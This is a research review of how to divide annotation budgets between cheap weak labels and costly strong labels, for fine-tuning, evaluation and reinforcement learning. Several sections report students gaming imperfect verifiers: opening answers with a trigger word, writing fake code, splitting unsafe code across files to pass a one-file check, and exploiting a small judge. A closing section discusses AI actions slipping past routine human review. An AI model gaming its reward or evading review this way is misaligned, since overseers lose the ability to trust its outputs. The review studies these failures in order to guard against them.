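If the errors are random, the best student still scores highest. With the one-file rule, the ranking reverses, and a buyer who stops training when agreement peaks will stop after the student has copied every mistake.

This difference probably explains why the literature disagrees. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues that even a small set of noisy labels is reliable for choosing a model, and *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) uses such a set to decide when to stop training. The 2020 proof assumes that the chance of an error depends only on an example's true class, which isn't true of a rule that fails on one kind of flaw.

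*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) presents Label Wave, a method for deciding when to stop training without held-back labels. It tracks how many of the student's predictions change during training, and it gave better stopping points than a held-back set did. It may not work as well with the one-file rule, because a student could learn a consistent mistake without any unusual change in its predictions.

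### How much older methods relied on correct labels

Weak supervision trains models on labels from rules and other cheap sources. Researchers in the field usually kept some correct labels for validation, which *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision* (2022) calls standard practice. In *Weaker Than You Think* (2023), Zhu, Shen and colleagues tested how much weak supervision methods depended on those correct labels.

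The researchers used eight English datasets whose weak labels came from simple rules, such as keyword matches. Each dataset had between 1,749 and about 115,000 weakly labelled training examples, and between 178 and 12,000 correctly labelled validation examples. They compared plain fine-tuning on the weak labels with four more elaborate methods, all using the small language model RoBERTa-base.

The first experiment varied the labels used to choose the settings and the stopping point. Every method beat the rules that had produced its training labels when these labels were correct, but with weak labels the methods barely beat the rules and did no better than with random settings. The benefit of adding correct labels usually levelled off at around 30 per class, or 60 in total for a yes-or-no task.

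They then trained directly on the correct labels for a fixed 6,000 steps with randomly picked settings, so they didn't need to hold any labels back. With fewer than five correct labels per class, COSINE, one of the best elaborate methods, still did better. With ten per class, direct training beat it on three of the four text classification tasks. Direct training needed more labels for finding names in text, about 50 correctly labelled sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other.

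The same correct labels can be used for both checking and training. In another test, the researchers used them to choose the settings and stopping point for training on weak labels, then continued training on the same correct labels. With this second stage, plain fine-tuning matched or beat the elaborate methods. But with 50 correct labels per class, the weak labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

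This is close to the sequential fine-tuning that Mallen and Belrose used, except that they used held-back weak labels to decide when to stop the weak stage. A buyer could use the strong labels for that decision before training on them, at no extra labelling cost.

When to stop training matters because RoBERTa-base, like the student models of Burns and colleagues, got worse if it trained on weak labels for too long. Versions pretrained on far less text fitted the weak labels sooner and had trouble becoming more accurate than those labels at any point.

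The second stage worked best when about half of the correct labels contradicted the weak ones, and much worse when over 70% agreed with them. If the weak labels are 90% accurate, about 90% of randomly chosen strong labels will agree with them. This is another reason to use some strong labels on examples that the weak labels probably got wrong.

### The reply with harder tasks

In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reproduced these results on the old datasets but argued that the tasks were too easy. They added tasks with more classes, rarer classes and specialist content, and wrote better rules. They then looked for the number of correct labels at which training on those labels alone worked as well as training on both correct and weak labels.

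This took fewer than 200 correct labels on four of the six older datasets tested, but more than 1,000 on bank customers' queries and on product reviews. The next table shows two other tasks: finding relations between chemicals and proteins, scored by accuracy, and finding unfair terms in online contracts, scored by F1.

| Task | Correct labels | With weak labels | Without weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
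| Chemicals and proteins | 100 | 62.5% | 50.4% |
| Chemicals and proteins | 401 | 72.6% | 68.4% |
| Chemicals and proteins | 1,607 | 82.0% | 81.6% |
| Unfair terms | 50 | 0.345 | 0.165 |
| Unfair terms | 200 | 0.582 | 0.347 |

The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. The bank queries have 77 classes, so 1,000 labels is only about 13 per class, close to the ten that Zhu and colleagues found were often enough. Over 90% of the contract sentences belong to one class, so 200 random labels contain fewer than 20 examples of the other eight classes combined. Weak labels are therefore most useful when classes are numerous or rare, and many security flaws are rare.

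Zhang and colleagues also used some correct labels to write their rules, including 250 for the product reviews. Their comparison counts only the validation labels, so it somewhat understates how many correct labels were needed to produce and use the weak ones.

### Fresh labels for the final measurement

Testing a student on strong labels that were used to train or choose it overestimates its accuracy. Suppose a buyer tries 20 settings that all give 90% accuracy and scores each on 100 strong labels. Each score has a standard error of three points. If the scores varied independently, the best would be about five or six points too high on average. The actual overestimate would be smaller because the students share the same test examples, but an unbiased measurement still requires strong labels that weren't used for training or selection.

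The number of new strong labels needed for checking depends on the precision the buyer wants and hardly at all on the training budget. For a student with 90% accuracy, a standard error of two percentage points takes 225 strong labels, and one point takes 900. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the student has to get about 300 in a row right. If each label is a security engineer's verdict at $150, that check costs $45,000. The budgets in Mallen and Belrose leave out the labels used to measure final accuracy, and 225 of them would use up most of a $257 budget.

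Weak labels alone can't replace these, however many there are. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the bias of an uncorrected score as

(1 − q₀) + θ·(q₀ + q₁ − 2)

where θ is the student's true accuracy, q₁ is the chance that the weak labeller accepts a right answer, and q₀ is the chance that it rejects a wrong one. If both are 0.9, a student that is 95% accurate appears to be 86% accurate, and one that is 99% accurate appears to be 89% accurate.

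### Correcting weak labels with a strong subsample

The buyer can remove this bias by getting weak labels for N examples and strong labels for a random n of them. Each label gives the student a score of 1 if it matches the student's answer and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate of the student's accuracy is then

average strong score on n + λ·(average weak score on N − average weak score on n)

Suppose the student scores 93% on the strong labels. Measured against the weak labels, it scores 85% on those examples and 86% on all N, which suggests that the strong sample was slightly harder than usual. With λ = 1, the estimate is 93 + (86 − 85) = 94%. The weak labels' bias cancels because it appears in both weak-label averages.

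Let σ² be the variance of the strong scores and ρ the correlation between strong and weak scores. The weak score predicts a part of the strong score with variance ρ²σ², and the buyer can average this part over all N examples. The rest has variance (1 − ρ²)σ², and only the n strong labels can measure it. With the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

σ²·[(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

The budget is best spent when an extra dollar reduces the variance equally for either kind of label, which happens when (1 − ρ²)/(c_s·n²) = ρ²/(c_w·N²). The best ratio is therefore

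N/n = √(ρ²·c_s / ((1 − ρ²)·c_w))

*Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) derives the same square-root rule for a related problem. Reaching a given precision costs (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ/√k)² times as much as it would with strong labels alone, where k is the cost ratio.

| Correlation ρ | Best N/n at k = 10 | Relative cost at k = 10 | Relative cost at k = 100 | Relative cost at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
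| 0.5 | 1.8 | 105% | 84% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 73% | 46% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 52% | 28% | 22% |

For example, estimating the accuracy of a student that is right 80% of the time to a standard error of two percentage points takes 400 strong labels, which cost $400 at $1 each. With ρ = 0.8 and weak labels at 10 cents, about 205 strong labels and 863 weak ones give the same precision for $291, a saving of 27%. With ρ = 0.5, combining the two costs 5% more than using strong labels alone. Adding weak labels saves money only if ρ is greater than 2√k/(k + 1). This threshold is 0.94 at a cost ratio k of 2, 0.57 at 10 and 0.20 at 100.

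As in Huang and Xu's setting, the best ratio of weak to strong labels doesn't depend on the budget, because the strong labels are used to subtract the weak labels' systematic error. With ρ = 0.8 and a cost ratio of 10, 30% of the money should go to weak labels at any budget.

### Good students are harder to check

The correlation also depends on the student. The next table assumes weak labels that are 90% accurate with random errors.

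| Student's accuracy | Correlation ρ | Relative cost at k = 10 | Strong labels saved if weak labels are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.73 | 84% | 53% |
| 90% | 0.62 | 96% | 39% |
| 95% | 0.50 | 105% | 25% |
| 99% | 0.26 | 110% | 7% |

When the student is rarely wrong, most disagreements between it and the weak labels come from errors in the weak labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the weak judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no correction of this kind can cut the number of strong labels by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

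The correlation falls further when the student copies its supervisor's mistakes. A student that had copied all of them would agree with every weak label, so those labels would contain no information about its accuracy. The buyer should therefore get the weak labels for checking from a different source than the ones for training.

### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians have used this kind of two-stage sampling for decades. They call it prediction-powered inference (PPI) when the weak scores come from a machine learning model. The original version sets λ to 1, while a later one, PPI++, estimates the best λ from the data. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found that PPI++ gave confidence intervals 35% to 55% narrower than the original PPI.

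*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) also lets the probability of getting a strong label vary between examples. The best probability is proportional to the square root of the weak label's expected squared error, up to a maximum of 1. If that error is nine times as large for one kind of code as for another, the first kind should get strong labels three times as often. The estimate stays unbiased because each correction is weighted by the inverse of the example's probability of getting a strong label.

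They tested this by estimating the share of prompts for which a judge preferred GPT-4's answer to Claude 2.1's. The strong label was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the weak labeller was a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, the method needed about 40% of the budget that strong labels alone required.

That saving depended on strong labels from comparisons between other models, which the researchers had used to train the weak labeller and to decide how often to buy a strong label. Without such data, they first bought 200 strong labels to estimate what they needed, and the gains were smaller. Strong labels alone can achieve an error of five points with at most 100 labels, so a buyer who wants only a rough measurement doesn't need to buy the initial 200.

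Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, extend PPI to several cheap labellers with different prices. Their method, MultiPPI, works as follows:

1. Collect some examples with labels from every source, and estimate how the scores vary together.
2. Calculate how many examples to send to each labeller or combination of labellers, and how much weight to give their answers.
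3. Buy those labels and combine them with the original examples.

In three tests with 250 strong labels, it beat PPI++ using any single labeller or all of them together. It relied on cheap labellers at small budgets and added more expensive ones at larger budgets. This doesn't contradict the fixed ratio above, because the number of strong labels couldn't grow. Once N is large, the term (1 − ρ²)/250 makes up most of the variance, and only a labeller with a higher correlation can reduce it.

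Paying more didn't always raise the correlation. When the target was people's preferences between two chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with human labels no better than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, so using Pro alone was never the best choice. In a test on mathematical proofs, letting the labeller reason for longer raised the correlation but didn't generally reduce the bias, which the strong labels removed anyway. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) combines the two extensions by choosing the cheap labellers separately for each example.

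### Finding the better of two students

A buyer choosing between two students only needs to know which is more accurate. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compare two ways to use a fixed number of noisy labels for this choice. The buyer can label many examples once, or label fewer examples several times and take a majority vote. They prove that for yes-or-no questions and a large enough budget, labelling each example once gives the best chance of picking the better student. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings, including small budgets, and found no real exception.

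Labelling each example three times and taking a vote works less well than labelling three times as many examples once, for much the same reason that it usually does in training. If a single label is right with probability q, a vote of three increases the better student's measured lead by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. But it leaves a third as many examples, which increases the random variation by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

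When two students are compared, only the examples on which they disagree affect the result. If they disagree on 10% of examples and one is two percentage points more accurate, detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 1,000 examples. But the buyer can run both students on these examples first and get strong labels for only the 100 or so on which they disagree.

The theorem assumes that every label is independent and more likely right than wrong on every example. It also assumes that labels are at least as accurate on examples only the better student gets right as on those only the worse student gets right, and that voting doesn't especially favour the better student. Dorner and Hardt make exceptions when the buyer needs the exact accuracy or when unlabelled examples are expensive. They warn that if labels are wrong more often than right, the worse student can rank higher.

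The theorem therefore doesn't justify checking with labels that have systematic errors. On flaws that span two files, a student that copied the one-file rule will score higher against the rule's labels than a correct student, however many of those labels the buyer collects. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly argues that comparing two models with a machine judge is more fragile than measuring one, because the judge's errors may differ between the two models.

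Weak labels can rank two students wrongly even if every label is more likely right than wrong. Suppose that only student A is right on 12% of examples and only student B on 8%, so A leads by four points. If the weak labels are 55% accurate on the first group and 80% on the second, A's measured lead is 0.1 × 12 − 0.6 × 8 = −3.6 points, and B appears to be better. A majority vote over repeated weak labels would correct this if their errors were independent, but it would take roughly 90 labels per example, which at a cost ratio of 10 would cost nine times as much as one strong label.

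## Does the trade-off hold in reinforcement learning?

In supervised fine-tuning, the student trains on a fixed set of purchased labels. In reinforcement learning, the student generates its own answers and a verifier marks them, so each mark works like a weak or strong label. Random errors in the marks have much the same effect as in supervised fine-tuning, but systematic errors can do more damage, because the student can learn to produce exactly the answers that a weak verifier wrongly accepts.

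### From labels to rewards

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. Suppose the student has to write programs without security flaws:

1. The student writes eight programs for the same task.
2. The verifier gives each program a reward, 1 if it accepts the program and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the program's advantage.
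4. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If the verifier accepts two of the eight programs, those two each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each have −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from them. With an accurate verifier, the student therefore learns only from tasks it gets right some of the time.

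The one-file security rule is more dangerous as a verifier than as a labeller. A student fine-tuned on the rule's labels can at worst copy its blind spot, but a student trained with the rule as its reward can learn to exploit that blind spot by spreading unsafe code across two files, until the rule accepts nearly everything the student writes.

### Two error rates and J

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Researchers often combine them into

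J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

If the rule accepts 20% of unsafe programs and rejects 10% of safe ones, safe programs receive an average reward of 0.9 and unsafe ones 0.2. J is the difference, 0.7. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. When J is 0, wrong answers receive the same average reward as correct ones, and when it is negative, they receive more. If both error rates equal η, J is 1 − 2η, the factor from the earlier formula for random errors.

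A verifier's J changes with what the student writes. If the student starts writing code with flaws that span two files and the false positive rate rises to 95%, the same rule has a J of −0.05.

### What J determines when errors are random

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that the sign of J determines whether the student learns, while its size determines only how fast. They model a single problem on which a share p of the student's answers are wrong. In the simplest version, the speed at which p falls is proportional to

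J·p²·(1 − p)² / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards 0. If J is negative, p rises towards 1.

To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight answers per problem. Unit tests gave the true verdicts, and they flipped some of them at random. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

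| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results fit the prediction about the sign of J, but the claim about its size needs qualifying. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as long at a J of 0.5. By their formula, however, this holds only while about half of the answers are wrong, and the slowdown grows as the student improves beyond that point. With both error rates at 25%, learning is about 3 times slower than with a perfect verifier when 10% of the answers are wrong, and nearly 9 times slower when 1% are.

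J alone doesn't determine the speed either. Of the two verifiers with a J of 0.3, the one with false positives did worse. The researchers connect this to their prediction about the late stage of training, but they predicted the opposite, that late progress would be faster without false negatives. The speed formula explains the result better. When 87% of answers are wrong, it gives a learning speed more than twice as high with only false negatives as with only false positives. At that stage, every answer accepted by the verifier with only false negatives is correct, compared with about 17% of those accepted by the other.

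The formula is still only a rough guide. It predicts about the same initial speed for the verifier with a J of 0.7 as for the better one at 0.3, but the first gained 5.8 points and the second gained 3.2.

The claim that noisy and clean training reach the same final accuracy is also still a prediction, because the runs stopped while the noisy ones were behind. The prediction assumes that nothing keeps the student close to the original model. Many training methods penalize moving away from that model, and with such a penalty the theory predicts that final accuracy depends on J.

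### Noise that changes every time

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, and the reward was the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, the researchers flipped the test results of all 16 programs together, with a set probability, and drew again each time the problem came up. The scores below are averages over three to six runs, each at its best point, on 90 other problems. Before this training, the model scored 0.487.

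| Groups with flipped results | J | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.599 |

The student still improved at a J of 0 because the researchers never flipped a separate penalty for answers without a proper code block. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval for the difference late in training ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than the table shows.

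Flipping a whole group does relatively little harm because it exactly reverses every advantage. If this happens 20% of the time, the average update still points in the right direction, at 60% of its normal size. With J at 0.8 in both cases, flipping 10% of the programs separately, which scrambles the ranking within a group, gave a score of 0.864, compared with 0.891 for flipping whole groups over the same number of steps.

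Plesner and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, each from 5% to 50%. The best scores ranged from 0.781, when both rates were 50%, to 0.906. This sweep can't show which kind of error is worse. For each group, the researchers decided separately whether to turn all passes into failures and whether to turn all failures into passes. If they did only one of these, every program got the same reward and the group had no effect on training. With one rate at 30% and the other at 5%, this happens to 32% of groups, regardless of which kind of error has the higher rate.

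In another experiment, language models judged whether each program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the student reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, but the decline with the smaller judge looks like the student learning to exploit the judge's errors.

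### Wrong answers that stay wrong

A wrong answer in an answer key stays the same throughout training. Earlier work had treated a set of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to mathematics problems as 100% wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of these answers by hand and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program hadn't recognised the same answer in a different form.

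They used GPT-5 Pro, a checking program and a second model to find more such cases, and removed 16.4% of the problems. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct answers. This was no better than rewarding the student only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

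These errors are harmful partly because the student already tends to make them. Its average reward was 149% higher with the wrong answers than with the correct ones, so training reinforced existing mistakes. Given several tries at each problem, the student solved fewer than it had before training. With half of the answers wrong, five improved algorithms, including one that the researchers had given the true error rates, all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on correct answers.

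Zhu and Kang then tested the effect of human labelling errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a set of questions paired with database queries, and corrected the 372 they found to be wrong. Training on the corrected set rather than the original raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters. They compared equal numbers of examples, so the result doesn't show whether spending the same money on a few thousand uncorrected examples would have worked as well.

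### Errors that the student can exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added systematic errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base to add and subtract long decimal numbers. With the error-free verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

False positives did the most damage. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the student learned to open with it, and its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the student learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented result. An answer can open with "Certainly" and still include correct arithmetic, but the imitation code replaced the arithmetic.

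The initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. The researchers then halved the range of accepted errors, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. The initial false positive rate fell, but the results got worse, especially for OLMo3-7B, probably because the student learned to over- or underestimate.

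False negatives mostly delayed learning. One verifier rejected every answer in English, so its false negative rate started near 100%. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task. But a model can't avoid false negatives that cover a whole subject, and it learns little in that subject.

### Which disagreements remain

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of verifier errors and find that most of the apparent contradictions come from comparing different kinds of error. The "good enough" result is about random errors that change each time, while the "destructive" result is about wrong answers that follow the student's own mistakes. The two hardly differ at a 10% error rate, with losses of 0.6 and 1.5 points on different tasks, but they diverge at higher rates.

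Training settings explain some other conflicts. One study in the review found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. It used a fixed training budget, penalised the student for moving away from the original model, and left out a common limit on the size of each update. Restoring that limit recovered about 6 points in a short test.

Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why the Qwen model improved. It may have seen the test during pretraining, or training may have amplified a useful habit of reasoning in code.

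Gupta and Joshi also consider it unresolved whether a buyer should maximise J or precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. They cite *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* as advising precision, but its current version states that the sweep can't support a general preference. The experiments by Rad and colleagues and by Egashira and colleagues are better evidence that false positives are more dangerous than false negatives.

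The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The review found no training studies in which an agent works through a long task and a verifier marks the result.

### Is a cheaper verifier with more answers the better buy?

In reinforcement learning, the buyer pays to generate each answer as well as to mark it. If errors are random, using more answers can make up for a cheaper verifier's lower J. Rad and colleagues roughly estimate that the number needed grows as 1/J. If random variation in the rewards limits progress, the number grows as 1/J², as in the earlier formula for random errors.

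Suppose a cheap verifier costs 0.1 cents per answer and has a J of 0.6, while an expensive one costs 5 cents per answer and has a J of 0.9. The table shows how many cents it costs with each verifier to make as much progress as one perfectly marked answer would give.

| Cost of generating an answer | Cheap, 1/J | Dear, 1/J | Cheap, 1/J² | Dear, 1/J² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 1.8 | 6.7 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
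| 5 cents | 8.5 | 11.1 | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| 20 cents | 33.5 | 27.8 | 55.8 | 30.9 |

A cheap verifier is the better choice when answers cost little to generate, and an expensive one is better when they cost a lot. An agent that works for hours on one program produces expensive answers, so saving a few cents on checking them makes little sense.

The prices in this example are invented, and none of the studies discussed here priced both the verifier and the answers. Rad and colleagues varied the error rates but kept the number of training steps fixed. Plesner and colleagues compared two judges without giving a price for either. The larger judge uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it may not have cost more to run than the smaller one.

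The closest evidence in the review by Gupta and Joshi concerns training time. In one study, using a small model to recheck answers that a rule had rejected added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each training step take 6% longer. In another, combining a rule with a model-based verifier added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. Neither study seems to have tested what the same extra time would have achieved with the original verifier.

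A more expensive verifier isn't always more accurate. On one mathematics test, a simple rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

The calculation no longer applies if the student can exploit the verifier's errors, because grading more answers gives it more chances to find them. With the 4-billion-parameter judge, training beyond 40 steps made the student worse, so the low price per answer was no reason to buy more.

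The buyer can also mix verifiers. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty verifier with the perfect one. Using the perfect one on every tenth step was enough to keep the student improving where it would otherwise have stalled. They had to use it on every second step to prevent a collapse. The student usually kept its trick but learned to combine it with correct work.

If a perfect verifier costs ten times as much per verdict as a faulty one, using the perfect verifier on every tenth step and the faulty one on the rest costs 81% less than using the perfect one throughout, and 47% of the spending goes to the faulty verifier. Using the perfect verifier on every second step saves 45%, and 9% of the spending goes to the faulty one. The right split therefore depends on whether the faulty verifier's errors would stall the student or make it collapse, which the buyer may not know in advance.

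Choosing carefully which problems get strong labels may reduce the cost. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the student's own majority answer served as the answer key. Buying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose at random. The buyer also needs some strong labels on the student's latest answers throughout training, because a false positive rate measured at the start can soon be out of date.

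### Fine-tuning data or reinforcement learning data?

Developers also have to divide their annotation budget between demonstrations for fine-tuning and data for the reinforcement learning that follows. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) studied this split with over 1,000 training runs, mainly of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on summarising, helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics. The second stage mostly used DPO, which trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so the student has no live verifier to exploit.

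With fewer than 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, spending a growing share on comparisons worked better. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75%.

Training without demonstrations worked badly, particularly in mathematics. The untrained model often gave an answer without any reasoning, and DPO discourages large departures from the model it starts with. When up to 10% of the examples were demonstrations, the student learned the expected format, and its results on tests such as GSM8K improved by 15% to 20%.

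Wang and colleagues asked how precisely a buyer needs to choose the split. They compared five splits, from no demonstrations to only demonstrations, on similar tasks with models of up to 14 billion parameters. On most tasks, 55% to 75% of the range of possible splits gave a score within 10% of the best. The pattern was similar when they replaced DPO with GRPO, though the results varied more.

A 10% tolerance is so generous that in Mallen and Belrose's $257 test with weak labels at 10 cents, buying only weak labels would count as near-optimal, even though the mixture was at least three points better. The plateau also tends to look wider for larger models, partly because they score higher and 10% of a higher score is a bigger margin.

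Good splits for a small model usually remained good for a larger one. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the following procedure:

1. Train the smallest model in the family with each of the five splits, using the full budget that the large model will have.
2. Find the splits that score within 5% or 10% of the best.
3. Use the middle of that range for the large model.

In tests with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the chosen split was near-optimal for the larger model in 94.3% of cases with a 5% tolerance and 97.1% with a 10% tolerance. But a buyer who accepts a 10% loss could often skip the search and divide the budget equally, because any unbroken range that covers more than half of the possible splits includes an even split.

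The search reduces computing time but not annotation costs. To test demonstrations alone and comparisons alone at the full budget, the buyer must buy a full budget's worth of each, spending twice the planned amount. The method is therefore most useful when the data already exist. The main results also leave out the small budgets at which Raghavendra and colleagues found that demonstrations alone worked best.

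### When demonstrations and comparisons differ in price

When demonstrations and comparisons differ in price, as weak and strong labels do, each type's share of the examples differs from its share of the spending. Raghavendra and colleagues found that a demonstration from GPT-4o cost about twice as much as a comparison, and they estimate a ratio between one and two for human annotators. They also simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5 for mathematics and instruction-following. In most cases, buying some demonstrations first and spending most of the remaining budget on comparisons worked best. Spending a larger share on demonstrations was better only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

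Wang and colleagues measured the split in dollars and made demonstrations one, two, five or ten times as expensive as comparisons. The plateau generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive. They left out buying only comparisons because it consistently did worse.

These results don't show how to divide money between weak and strong labels, because demonstrations and comparisons can each be weak or strong. A security engineer could write a safe program or compare two programs, and so could a contractor with two minutes. Both studies kept human and machine data separate when comparing the two types, so similar performance across a wide range of splits between demonstrations and comparisons doesn't mean that the buyer can replace the engineer with the contractor without much loss.

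The two choices also affect each other. Ye and colleagues found that DPO works poorly when both the demonstrations and the comparisons are unreliable. The advice to spend most of a large budget on comparisons may therefore apply only when the comparisons are fairly accurate. To test that, researchers would have to price weak and strong versions of both demonstrations and comparisons and vary all four amounts, which none of these studies did.

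## What does this mean for systems more capable than their evaluators?

So far, the buyer could always get a strong label by paying enough for it. This may not hold when the student is more capable than the people judging it. If an expert needs days to judge a piece of the student's work, the earlier results still apply, but with a much higher cost ratio. If no expert can judge it at any price, the buyer has to train on strong labels for other examples and rely on the student to generalise from them.

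### When a correct judgement is possible but slow

Scalable oversight is the problem of judging an AI system's actions well enough to train it or stop it doing harm, even when it is very capable. Shlegeris argues that a system that takes too many actions for people to understand in the time available is a more central case than the one people often discuss, where the actions are too subtle for any human to understand. In the first case, a person could eventually understand each action, so the aim is to get better judgements from the same amount of human time.

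For systems more capable than their evaluators, the important quantity is the budget per action. Suppose a company's coding agents submit a million changes a year, and its engineers have 10,000 hours to review them. That allows 36 seconds per change. If a proper investigation takes two hours, the engineers can investigate only 5,000 changes, or 0.5%, and the rest get a weaker check.

Shlegeris admits that for the subtlest actions, it makes no difference whether a review is impossible or would use up the project's whole budget. But Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early systems that aren't much smarter than people. It seems quite plausible that such a system could get a dangerous action past a routine review, but implausible that it could get one past a review that used the whole budget.

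Shlegeris also distinguishes throughput, the number of judgements a budget buys, from delay, the time until each one arrives. Hiring more engineers raises throughput, but a two-hour investigation still takes two hours, and an agent that needs permission to run a command has to wait for it. In reinforcement learning, a student that updates every ten minutes will have changed 12 times before the label arrives, and training works worse with labels that late. The budget equation includes the price of labels but not the delay, so it understates the disadvantage of strong labels for live decisions.

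### Do more capable students need fewer, better labels?

Shlegeris's case for buying far fewer and much more expensive labels depends on sample efficiency, which is how much a student learns from each label. Higher efficiency isn't enough by itself, because if a student needs a tenth as many labels of either kind, one strong label is still worth the same number of weak ones.

In the two-estimate model, greater sample efficiency shifts spending towards strong labels only if the developer doesn't cut the budget to match. Suppose a student learns ten times as much from every label, so the variance of both kinds falls from 1 to 0.1, while the weak labels' systematic error stays at 0.1. The weak labels then reach their limit sooner, so at a cost ratio of 10 the developer should stop after about 22 of them instead of 216. With a budget of $100, the weak share of spending falls from 22% to 2%. But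 if the developer also cuts the budget to $10, the weak share stays at 22%.

Larger students did need fewer labels in Mallen and Belrose's experiments. For reinforcement learning, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They fitted the share of test problems that a student gets wrong, L, to

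log L = E − s·log D, with s = s_max / (1 + N₀/N)

where D is the amount of training data, N is the number of parameters, and E is the student's starting level. The learning efficiency s determines how quickly errors fall. At an efficiency of 0.2, halving the error rate takes 32 times as much data. At 0.25, it takes 16 times as much.

Efficiency rose with size, but the gains shrank beyond 32 billion parameters, and the formula implies that efficiency has a maximum, however large the model. A fit to the smaller models predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's progress well, and the same formula fitted Llama 3 models. Making models larger may therefore not reduce the number of labels needed much further, although larger models also start with fewer errors. The study used correct answers throughout, so it doesn't show how label quality affects these results.

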